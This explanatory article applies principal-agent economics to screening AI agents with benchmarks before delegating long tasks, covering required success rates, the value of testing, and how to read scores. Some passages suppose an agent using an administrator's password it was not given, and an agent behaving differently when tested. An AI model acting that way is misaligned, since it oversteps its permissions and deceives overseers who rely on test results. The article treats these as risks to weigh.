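# Screening AI agents with capability benchmarks before delegating long tasks

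## What a principal does not know before delegating to an AI agent

Screening an AI agent means testing whether it is likely to do a job well enough before giving it the job. People who delegate work usually know less than they would like about whoever will do it, a problem much older than AI. Economists worked out the theory of this problem in the 1970s, mostly with used cars, job applicants and insurance customers as their examples. Researchers in law, information systems and computer science have since applied it to AI.

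Suppose a firm wants to move ten years of customer and order records from an old database to a new one. A skilled engineer would need about a week, but the firm could instead use an AI agent to read the old tables, decide how each field maps onto the new structure, write and run the conversion scripts, and check the results. The vendor advertises a high score on a well-known programming test, and the firm has watched a ten-minute demonstration. The firm would lose a few days if the migration failed visibly, but it might not find out for months if thousands of orders were quietly attached to the wrong customers.

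The firm here is the principal, the party that hands over a task and bears the result. A principal can also be a person or another AI system. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives that role to a supervising AI system that divides a task among specialised ones. The agent is the complete AI system that acts over many steps. It includes a language model, its tools and permissions, and a harness, which is the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses the older word "scaffolding" for the harness and sorts what it supplies into planning, memory and tool use. The same model in another harness, or with permission to write to the database as well as read it, is a different agent for the firm's purposes, and one agent's score does not automatically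 apply to the other.

The migration is a long-horizon task, meaning it has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. The dependence matters as much as the length, because a wrong mapping on the first day carries over into every script the agent writes afterwards.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment to do them in, and a grader, so that different agents get comparable scores. Kolt's examples include WebArena, which places agents in a realistic web environment, and SWE-bench, which draws its tasks from real issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. Here is an invented item, similar to the firm's job but much smaller.

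| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Move the customer table to the new database and convert phone numbers to international format. |
| Environment | Sealed copies of both databases. The old one holds 50,000 customer rows, 300 of them duplicates. |
| Tools and limits | A command line and a database client, no internet, two hours. |
| Grader | A script that counts the rows, compares 200 records with known right answers, and checks that every order still points to its customer. |
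| Result | Pass if every check succeeds, otherwise fail. |

If the benchmark has 200 such items and the agent passes 140, its score is 70%. What that score means depends on how the items are graded. The script in this item checks for 50,000 rows, so it would fail an agent that sensibly merged the duplicates and pass one that left the database password in a public log file. Other benchmarks grade with a written rubric, a second model or a human judge, and each of these also misses some things.

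### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists use "hidden information" for what the principal cannot see about the agent before delegating, such as its real ability, and "hidden action" for what the principal cannot see of the agent's conduct afterwards. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) includes both in one model. The agent has a type θ, its productive qualities, and takes an action a, the effort it puts in. The job yields a value Z(θ, a), which also depends partly on luck. The principal observes neither θ nor a, so it can base the payment p only on the outcome, and it keeps Z − p(Z). After one bad job, the principal cannot tell whether the agent was weak, careless or unlucky, and one good job is nearly as hard to interpret. Principals screen agents to try to learn about θ before the contract starts.

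Hidden action creates moral hazard, and the standard remedy is pay that depends on results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a mine that yields $2,000 if the employee finds gold and $500 otherwise. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. Under a flat wage, the employee has no reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. In their example, a $100 bonus paid only when gold is found makes hard work worthwhile for the employee and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

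Hidden information creates adverse selection, which Akerlof (1970) explained with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and half are lemons, or defective cars. A buyer would pay up to $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a lemon, while an owner would accept no less than $8,000 for a good car and $3,000 for a lemon. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows which kind a car is, so a buyer will pay at most the average value, 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $4,000 = $7,000. That is less than owners of good cars will accept, so they withdraw. Buyers see that only lemons remain and offer at most $4,000. Each good car left unsold means a lost gain of $2,000.

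The general condition appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the economics prize that Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz shared. Good cars leave the market when

v_H > λw_L + (1 − λ)w_H,

where λ is the share of lemons, w_L and w_H are what a lemon and a good car are worth to a buyer, and v_H is what a good car is worth to its owner. With the prices above, that happens once lemons make up more than a third of the stock.

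The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own example, where nobody buys a car at any price. Quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars with quality below p. The average quality of those cars is p/2, so they are worth an average of 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price.

Real markets rarely look this bad, and the evidence for the theory is mixed. The Academy cites a study of second-hand small trucks that found no support for it, and a study of car insurance that found no tendency for riskier drivers to choose better cover. But a study of dismissed workers found, as the theory predicts, that they fared worse than similar workers who lost their jobs because a firm closed. Some results may be weak because people take steps against the problem, which hides it from the data. Akerlof lists guarantees,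 brand names and licences as examples.

### Signalling and screening

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence studied how the informed side can signal its quality. Suppose an able worker is worth $60,000 to an employer and a less able one $40,000, and that schooling does not change what either is worth. A year of schooling costs the able worker $5,000 in money and effort, and the less able worker $10,000. Employers pay the higher wage to anyone with s years of schooling. If the wage is treated as a single payment, the less able worker does not study when 10,000s exceeds the $20,000 gain, and the able worker studies when 5,000s is less than it. Any requirement between two and four years therefore separates the two groups, and two years, or slightly more, does so at the lowest cost. If a year cost both workers the same, no requirement would separate them. Spence's central result is that a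 signal works only if it is sufficiently harder for the worse candidate to send.

A vendor's benchmark score is an informative signal as long as a high score is much harder to reach with a weak agent than with a strong one. It becomes less informative if the vendor can easily raise it by preparing for the test, which is one reason vendor-run tests and certificates need checking.

In a 1976 article on insurance, Michael Rothschild and Stiglitz asked what the uninformed side can do. An insurer cannot see which customers are accident-prone, but it can offer full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. If the deductible on the cheap policy is just large enough, high-risk customers choose full cover and low-risk customers choose the cheap policy, so their choices reveal their risk. A single policy for everyone does not last, because a competitor can attract the low-risk customers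 by offering slightly less cover at a lower premium. Under some conditions the model has no stable outcome.

Screening in this literature therefore means offering a menu of contracts from which the informed party chooses, without a test. The Academy notes that Stiglitz used "screening" in 1975 for what economists now call signalling. Writers on AI use the word more broadly than economists do, for any effort the principal makes to learn about the agent, with tests as the main case.

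### From used cars to AI agents

Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, explicitly treat the adopting organisation as the principal and the language model as the agent, and write that a benchmark "can serve as a screening mechanism". When they discuss choosing a model, however, they classify published benchmark results as signalling, along with model cards (a developer's short documentation of a model). Screening then means that the organisation itself runs benchmarks on models that nobody has yet assessed, or attacks a model with prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. This second classification seems better, because a score is weaker evidence when the seller chose the test and decided whether to publish the result. Their framework is based on existing literature reviews, not on observing firms, and it focuses more on whether a model is honest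 and harmless than on whether it can finish a week's work.

Kolt treats choosing an agent as a problem of information asymmetry, and observes that users will know little about an agent's abilities and limitations before deployment, especially in a new setting. He adds that goals that are hard to express as a metric beforehand tend to be hard to measure afterwards too. In the migration, a firm with no test for wrongly attached orders will therefore struggle to screen for that error or notice it later. Zhang and colleagues expect adverse selection to be strongest when an agent is new and the public has little experience of it. They regard benchmark scores as a form of certification whose link to real-world performance is often "tenuous".

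The analogy is imperfect in several ways. The economists' agent shirks or misrepresents itself because it gains by doing so, but an AI agent may have no interests of its own. Kolt finds the evidence for self-interest in current agents limited, though growing, while Rauba and colleagues think experiments have already shown models pursuing goals nobody gave them. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an essay written in collaboration with Tom Davidson, points out that the standard models assume paid agents and suggests that computing power could take the place of wages. The dispute over interests matters little for judging competence, since an agent with no interests can still lack the skill to work with databases. It matters more for the insurance-style menu of contracts, which cannot sort agents that are indifferent between them.

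The vendor probably holds much of the private knowledge about an agent. It may know which tests it ran but didn't publish, and which kinds of task tend to go wrong. A firm could offer vendors a choice between an hourly fee and a larger fee paid only if the firm accepts the migration. This choice might sort vendors by their confidence in their agents, since a vendor with doubts would have reason to prefer the hourly fee. The vendor's interests can also affect how the agent behaves. Zhang and colleagues note that charging by the token, the unit of text a model processes, rewards needlessly long output.

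Perhaps nobody knows how good the agent is at this job. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the agent is uncertain of its own type, and some of its qualities show only in real work. Under Akerlof's theory, the market survives in this case. If neither side in the two-quality example could tell a lemon from a good car, owners would value an average car at $5,500 and buyers at $7,000, so they would trade. Shared ignorance removes adverse selection but not the risk of a bad purchase, so the firm still has reason to test the agent, even if it trusts the vendor completely.

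The principal also often has information that the agent lacks. The firm's staff may know that status code 7 meant "refunded" until 2019 and "disputed" afterwards, but may never have written it down, and an agent can fail because it lacks that one fact. The standard models also fit poorly here because, according to the essay on AI risk, most of them assume a principal who knows every action open to the agent. A firm that gives an agent database credentials is unlikely to have thought of everything the agent could do with them. The essay's search found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

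### Four unknowns

The firm does not know the agent's ability, reliability, disposition or fit. Ability is whether the agent can do work of this kind and difficulty at all. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose each passes 80% of attempts on ten tasks, but one always fails the same two tasks while the other fails each task one time in five. The firm can give the first agent the eight tasks it always passes and keep the other two for its own engineers, but it has to check everything the second agent does.

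Disposition is how an agent acts when it could exceed its authority. For example, halfway through the migration, the agent might lack permission to read one table and find an administrator's password in an old script. It could stop and ask, or use the password. Greater ability does not ensure that it will ask, and may make the problem worse, since a more capable agent can find more ways around an obstacle. Disposition is also hard to test because an agent may behave differently during a test.

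Fit is how well the agent's ability carries over to the principal's own data, tools, conventions and standard of acceptable work. Kolt's example is a generic AI assistant that someone wants to use for a specialised business task. Fit depends on the principal as much as on the agent, so a vendor cannot measure it alone.

A capability benchmark mainly provides evidence about ability. It can also provide some evidence about reliability if the testers run each item several times and publish the spread along with the average. The invented customer-table item contains no stray password, so a pass is no evidence about disposition. None of the item's 50,000 rows came from the firm's own database, either.

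## Deciding how good the agent has to be

An agent that does acceptable work 70% of the time is good enough for some jobs and much too risky for others. The required success rate for a job is the lowest chance of acceptable work at which delegating beats the best alternative, such as giving the job to the firm's own engineer. A leaderboard doesn't provide this rate, because it compares agents only with one another. The firm can work out the rate before looking at any scores, and probably should, since an impressive score makes it tempting to lower the standard.

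### What to write down

For one day's work from the migration, moving the customer table, the firm needs an acceptance standard such as "every order still points to its customer, and status codes keep their meaning". Subjective jobs are harder to set a standard for. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists subjectivity among eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it. No script can decide whether a logo is compelling, so a person has to stay involved and judge it.

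The firm also needs to estimate the cost of a failure that nobody notices. This depends on two other characteristics on the list, criticality (how severe the consequences are) and reversibility. A draft is easy to throw away, but it may be impossible to restore a deleted database or recall an email to a customer. The cost also grows the longer an error stays undetected. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) counts that whole period as part of the cost of verification, even if the checking itself takes minutes. Wrongly attached orders, for example, cost more with every month that invoices go to the wrong people.

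Reviewing an agent's work also takes time, often a lot of it. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work that would take 404 minutes to do.

Finally, the firm should write down what it would do if it didn't delegate the task to this agent. It might give the task to the engineer, use another agent or leave the table where it is. The agent has to do better than the best of these alternatives.

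### The required success rate

Let V be the value of acceptable work, L the loss from an undetected failure, c the cost of running the agent, and B the net value of the best alternative. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and nobody notices when it fails, delegating is worth pV − (1 − p)L − c on average. The firm should delegate if that is at least B. Rearranging gives the required success rate:

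p* = (B + c + L) / (V + L).

Suppose the finished table is worth $1,000, an undetected failure costs $2,000 and the agent costs $50 to run. The engineer would charge $600 and always do acceptable work, so B is $1,000 − $600 = $400. The agent's required success rate is then (400 + 50 + 2,000) / (1,000 + 2,000), or about 82%.

Now add a review that costs r and catches a share d of failures. If a caught failure is worth nothing but does no harm, the formula becomes

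p* = (B + c + r + (1 − d)L) / (V + (1 − d)L).

With a review that costs $100 and catches 80% of failures, the required rate falls to 950 / 1,400, or about 68%. The same agent and the same engineer give very different answers when the loss changes:

| Loss from an undetected failure | Required rate without review | Required rate with review |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 45% | 55% |
| $2,000 | 82% | 68% |
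| $20,000 | 97% | 91% |

Review raises the bar in the top row because it costs $100 and prevents no loss.

The assumption that the engineer never fails is generous. If the engineer succeeds with probability h and charges H, and a human failure costs as much as an agent's, the formula without review simplifies to

p* = h − (H − c) / (V + L).

So the agent's success rate can be lower than the engineer's by up to the money saved divided by the stakes. If the engineer succeeds 95% of the time, the agent's required success rate falls from 82% to 77%. As the stakes rise, the required rate approaches the engineer's success rate rather than 100%. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a threshold of a similar form for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant.

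Firms often can't estimate L, but they can use the formula to work out the largest loss they could tolerate. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, delegating the customer table without review pays as long as an undetected failure costs less than $4,500. Lijo (2026) does a similar calculation in *Counting the Bandages* for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4, consultants using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for consultants without it. The time saved was worth the extra errors only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

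### How review changes the bar

A caught failure often still has some value, because the engineer can then do the job. If redoing it recovers the full $400, the required rate in the example falls again, from 68% to about 58%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this arrangement in more detail. In its model, the chance of catching an error rises with review effort, but with diminishing returns.

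GDPval gives an especially low bar. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the expert would need alone, and w the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human's. This saves time whenever w is greater than (M + R)/H, or about 27 to 28%. The expert worked at 0.87 times the unaided speed with GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, and at 1.12 times with GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39%.

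The bar is so low because the calculation assumes that the expert catches every failure, but Lijo points out that any real review misses some. He also tested what happens when a reviewer trusts the work too much. An AI reviewer checked briefs drafted by another AI system, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. No wrong figures got through when he told the reviewer the true error rate, but when he told it the rate was 3%, it mostly stopped checking, and wrong figures survived in 22.5% of the briefs. He tested only one reviewer model, on 40 drafts, and says the results are not direct evidence about people. Still, they suggest that an inflated benchmark score can make a weak agent look acceptable and also make its reviewers less careful.

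At the example's prices, a $100 review pays for itself only if the agent fails more than about 6% of the time, assuming a caught failure is worth nothing. A firm with good evidence that its agent is very reliable might do better to skip the review.

The person who makes this decision may not bear the loss. Huang and colleagues distinguish the worker who decides whether to delegate from the institution that depends on the result. A worker who saves a day by delegating, and would suffer little from a wrongly attached order, can rationally delegate too much and check too little. The L in the formula should therefore be the firm's loss, even if an employee chooses the agent.

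### What an average leaves out

The formula treats all undetected failures as equally bad, but most might cost a few hundred dollars and one might destroy the order history. A 1% chance of a $100,000 loss costs $1,000 on average, as much as the finished table is worth. Experts who rated GPT-5's losing work for Patwardhan and colleagues called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

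Averages also suit a firm that can survive the bad outcomes. Many small savings don't make up for a loss that would close the business, and an agent that handles hundreds of tables may make the same mistake in all of them. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that the risk that remains after safety measures is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. A firm could apply this by ruling out certain harms before calculating anything, for example by never giving the agent permission to delete the old database. It would then apply the formula to the remaining risks.

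The cost of repairs can also change the calculation. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that an agent that is cheaper per run can increase total spending if its output needs more rework. A nearly correct table might be worth $900 or take longer to fix than to redo, so a firm that expects many partial successes should price them separately.

### When a test is worth paying for

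The firm still doesn't know p, but for a single job it can put its average estimate into the formula, because the expected payoff is linear in p. Suppose it thinks the agent is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% success rate, or weak, with a 65% rate. The average is 80%, just below the required 82%, so the firm would give the job to the engineer.

A test could change that. Without review, delegating to the strong agent is worth $800 and delegating to the weak one loses $100. With a perfect test, the firm would delegate half the time and use the engineer the other half, averaging $600. The firm should pay at most $200 for the test, since that is how much more it would make than by using the engineer alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information this way, as the reduction in expected loss from using a signal optimally.

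Real tests make mistakes, so suppose the test identifies either kind of agent correctly 80% of the time. After a good result, delegating is worth 0.8 × $800 − 0.2 × $100 = $620. After a bad result, it is worth only $80, so the firm would use the engineer. The test is now worth $110. If the test were right only 55% of the time, delegating after a good result would be worth $395, still less than the engineer's $400. The firm would use the engineer whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing, even though it provides some information about the agent.

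Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test if it is in between. If the 80%-accurate test costs the firm $50, it is worth buying when the firm's initial estimate of the probability that the agent is strong is between about 36% and 73%.

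Higher stakes can make a test useless. If an undetected failure cost $20,000, even the strong agent would fall short of the required 97%, so a test showing that the agent was strong wouldn't justify delegating the task. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents that must decide whether to check a stored fact before acting on it. When a mistake would be harmful enough, no result from an imperfect check would justify acting, so running the check is wasteful.

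A firm with 50 similar tables to move can spread the cost of one test across all of them. It should decide in advance which results would lead it to delegate, since it doesn't need the test if it can't name any. How many tasks the test needs is a separate statistical question.

### Weighing ability against values

The agent may fail because it can't do the work or because it pursues something other than what the principal wants, and so far p has combined the two. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) separates them. In its model, the principal is uncertain about the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its values match the principal's) and its reach (which options and problems are open to it).

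A principal who shares the agent's values would let it decide anything only if she had what the paper calls total trust in it. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t as well. The condition is stricter if their values may differ. Once she learns what the agent believes and wants, her preferences between actions must agree with the agent's, which few principals could say of any agent.

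Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose the principal thinks rain is 50% likely, and the agent always forecasts either 60% or 40%. She believes it always rains after the higher forecast and never after the lower one, so the agent is badly underconfident. She should still let the agent decide whether to take a bet on rain, whatever the odds, because it will never do worse than she would alone and will sometimes do better. But after hearing a 60% forecast, she would want to accept some bets that the agent would turn down.

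Another example shows how accuracy and alignment trade off. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob is better informed because he learns one value that the box does not contain, but he values each outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. The extended version, by Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), lists all twelve possible cases. If Bob decides, Alice gets an average of 23/12, or about 1.92, which is less than 2, so she should open the box herself.

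If Bob shared Alice's values, his information would raise her average to about 2.33, so his bias lowers her average by more than his knowledge raises it. But misalignment harms the principal only when it changes what the agent does. If Bob's bias were smaller, so that he valued outcomes at 0.5 more or 1 less than Alice does, he would make the same choice as an unbiased Bob in every case, and she should delegate to him.

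Reach can matter more than either. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open only three boxes, while Bob can open those and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, her average payoff is about 0.67 and his is 1.9. Bob could charge her a fee of 1, which puts their interests in conflict, and she would still gain by delegating. Greater reach can also make things much worse if the extra options are bad. For example, the administrator rights that let an agent finish work a restricted agent can't also let it destroy more.

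The firm's choice between two agents has the same structure. Suppose Agent A never exceeds its permissions but succeeds only 80% of the time. Agent B succeeds 92% of the time, but in one job in 100 it uses an administrator's password it was not given, which costs an extra $5,000. At the earlier prices, and without review, Agent A is worth $350, less than the engineer, and Agent B is worth $660. The less aligned agent is the better choice here, and it remains better than the engineer until the misuse costs more than $31,000. If the misuse could expose every customer's records, the loss might easily exceed that.

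The model assumes that both sides maximise expected value with perfect consistency, which Herrmann and colleagues accept is rarely true, particularly of neural networks. It also needs a probability for the misuse, which a capability benchmark doesn't supply. The principal could learn by delegating repeatedly and watching what happens. This led to the right choice in the researchers' preliminary simulations, but they add that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

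## Choosing published benchmarks that resemble the task

Once a firm knows the success rate it needs, published benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to get about which agents might reach it. No public benchmark contains the firm's own job, so the firm has to judge how closely each benchmark resembles that job. It also has to check what each score measures, because scoring rules differ so much that two percentages may not be comparable.

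### Matching the job to the test

The firm can start by describing its job and each benchmark under the same six headings: domain, length, how much the agent must find out for itself, tools, contact with people, and the standard of success. A benchmark's sample tasks and grading rules are better guides for this than its name, since a label like "knowledge work" covers many jobs.

The benchmark's domain should closely match the task's, because an overall ranking can hide large differences between kinds of task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 tasks to do through a command line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average, but nearly all of its lead came from tasks that involve reproducing the behaviour of scientific or engineering software. On the other 47 tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better. For a firm planning a database migration,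 the document and data-engineering tasks would matter most. Astra solved all five of those, though five tasks are too few to establish a success rate. The tasks that involve repairing a faulty data pipeline are also relevant to the firm, and they make up half of the 24 that no model solved.

A task's length can mean the time a skilled person would need or the time the agent is allowed. Tasks in GDPval take an expert seven hours on average, while Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 limits each agent run to three hours. The limit affects the ranking, since 42% of the solutions came after the first hour and a one-hour limit would have moved Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth. Several of the benchmark's researchers work at Tencent, which develops Hunyuan hy4. A firm that can let an agent run overnight should therefore give less weight to rankings from short runs.

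A benchmark built around a long project doesn't always test whether early mistakes spoil later work. AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, simulates office projects that last several weeks. But according to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), agents do each task in a separate run, without their own earlier work. Later tasks may come with standard reference files instead, so an agent that did week one badly can still start week two with clean files. In the migration, the agent won't get clean files to replace its earlier mistakes. Some newer benchmarks come closer to these conditions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links professional assignments so that experience from one can help with the next. It also describes ClawMark, which simulates several days of work while the online services involved keep changing.

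Many jobs also require the agent to find information that isn't in the instructions. GDPval tasks come with at most 38 reference files, and at most 17 in the public subset. AA-Briefcase has nearly 2,000 files, including exports of 25,000 chat messages, and some files contradict each other. When it launched, the stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, but about 40% of those that needed five or more other files. A firm that keeps its knowledge in old emails should expect a similar drop from any score on tasks where the information is easy to find.

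The tools available in the benchmark should also match those in the task. Agents in AA-Briefcase can run code but have no internet access, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would do a job that depends on looking up current tax rules. Artificial Analysis also runs its own version of GDPval, in which agents can browse the web. The harness can also change the score, so the firm should note which one the testers used.

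Most long-task benchmarks don't let the agent interact with people. An agent in AA-Briefcase cannot ask a question or get feedback before it submits its work, but an agent doing the migration could ask the firm's staff what status code 7 used to mean. A test that doesn't allow questions may underrate an agent that asks good ones, and it doesn't show whether the agent would think to ask. Some benchmarks include simulated people, but they test a different kind of work, such as guiding a customer through technical support in τ²-Bench Telecom.

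The firm should also compare the benchmark's grading standard with its own. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, grades whether the software's maintainers would accept the agent's change. AutomationBench-AA, an office automation test run by Artificial Analysis, scores a task zero if the agent breaks any guardrail, however much of the task it finished. This scoring suits a firm that has ruled out certain harms in advance.

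After this comparison, the firm can ask whether each difference makes the benchmark easier or harder than the job. If the benchmark is easier in every respect, an agent that scores 40% on it is very unlikely to reach the required 82% on the job. If it is harder in every respect, a score above 82% is encouraging, and an agent with a low score may still be good enough. Usually some differences make the benchmark easier and others make it harder. The firm can then use the scores to choose two or three agents to try, but not as the p in its calculation.

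### Long-task benchmarks in late 2026

Most of the public evidence on long tasks comes from a few benchmarks. The original version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench had 46 tasks and a 90-minute limit. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, covers eleven fields from chip design to law. Under30CEO, a business news site, reports that SemiAnalysis designed GDPx partly because GDPval prompts include every detail needed for the task.

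*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers professional tasks in 55 sub-fields and draws on more than 250 industry experts. ShellBench covers everyday work, with short requests and realistically untidy collections of emails, receipts and spreadsheets (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Length | Grader | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | 90-minute limit | Automatic checks on subtasks | Grok 4.5: 19.6% fully complete |
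| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 | 3-hour limit | Automatic checks on subtasks | GPT-6 Astra: 42.9% fully complete |
| GDPval | 1,320, of which 220 public | 7 hours of expert work on average | Experts compare the result with a human's | GPT-5 (2025): 39% wins or ties |
| GDPx | Eleven fields | 8-hour limit | Pass/fail or partial credit, depending on the field | Claude Opus 5.5: 12% |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | About 20 minutes of agent time for leading models | AI judges use rubrics and compare submissions | Claude Sonnet 5.5: Elo rating of 1813 |
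| Agents' Last Exam | Over 1,000 | Long professional workflows | Checks on verifiable outcomes | Best pass rate on one leaderboard: 25% |
| ShellBench | 100 | Everyday tasks with several steps | Success and safety criteria | GPT-6 Astra: 62.5% |

These are leading results, except for GPT-5's GDPval score, which is more than a year old. The rows cannot be ranked against one another because ShellBench's 62.5% and GDPx's 12% come from very different work, and the two versions of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench differ in both tasks and time limits.

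An average across fields can mislead even within one benchmark. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report on GDPx, says that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, Astra would rank first. The report also says that Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task and the runner-up, Gemini 4 Carbon, cost $16.29. A firm that designs hardware should compare the agents' hardware scores and costs, and ignore the overall ranking.

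OSWorld 2.0 tests how well agents operate a computer, so it is useful if the firm's software has no programming interface. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, and its human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, which is close to the standard a principal applies.

### What the scores measure

The most common score is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent gets right on the first attempt. Testers who run each task several times usually report the average over all runs. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post on how to read such scores, distinguishes pass@1 from pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and its pass^3 is 0.8³ = 51.2%. Pass@3 is relevant only if the principal can let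 the agent try three times and can tell which attempts worked.

Comparing pass@1 with pass^k also shows whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some of them. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 62.5% of the time, but Rubio-Licht reports that its score fell to 49% over repeated tests. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* likewise puts the share of tasks it completed in all three runs at under half. If every task had carried the same 62.5% chance of success, Astra would have completed only about 24% of them in all three runs. It therefore seems to do roughly half the tasks dependably and to struggle with particular others.

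Partial credit rewards progress on tasks the agent doesn't finish. In the original Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each task into subtasks and calculate

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ,

where rₖ is the agent's score on subtask k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is the weight of that subtask. They report the average R along with the share of tasks on which R reaches 0.95 or 1. In version 2.0, Astra's average was 0.69, but it reached 0.95 on 48.1% of tasks and finished 42.9% completely.

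Partial credit is useful because ten of the 17 models in the original test completed no task in full, and a pass/fail score would have made them look equally weak. But an agent can earn partial credit for work that has no value to the principal. Suppose the migration has five equally weighted subtasks, and the agent does everything correctly except keep each order attached to its customer. It would score 0.8, but the firm couldn't use the resulting database.

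Scores with and without partial credit often circulate under the same benchmark's name. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 reportedly scored 20.6% for full completion, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 72.6% with partial credit. Because the scoring differs, the more than threefold gap doesn't show how far apart the models are.

Reported results on Agents' Last Exam vary even more widely. The paper puts the average full pass rate on its hardest tier below 1%, while PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* says that agents complete about a quarter of the tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro scores 74.4% on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, but even the top result leaves more than half of the 122 tasks unsolved, so that score must include credit for unfinished work.

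All-criteria scoring is much stricter because a task passes only if the work meets every item in the rubric. Surge AI uses it for GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on long professional documents. GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 25% of the tasks. Each task has about 13 criteria, so if the failures had been independent, only about 3% of the tasks would have passed. The failures were evidently concentrated in some of the tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, the best all-criteria score has since reached 33.4%.

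When AA-Briefcase launched in June 2026, the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. This probably understates how much of the work was usable, since some criteria are stricter than a client's would be. Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite*, a public sample about a business deal, includes a check on the names of hen-housing systems in New Zealand, which a report fails if it says "pasture-raised" where the official term is "free-range". A buyer might overlook that mistake in an internal note but object strongly to it in a document for a regulator. The firm has to read some of the criteria to know how much an all-criteria score matters.

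Elo ratings, which come from chess, are based on comparisons between agents. If two agents have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula gives the chance that a judge prefers A's work as

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

*How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI*, by the legal AI vendor Harvey, gives an example in which Harvey's own system, rated 1500, would beat a competitor rated 1333 in 72.34% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 lead Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with 1813 and 1800 points. By the same Elo formula, Sonnet would be preferred about 52% of the time, and the margins of error on the two ratings overlap. This conversion is only approximate because AA-Briefcase fits its ratings with a more elaborate model and mixes in rubric results.

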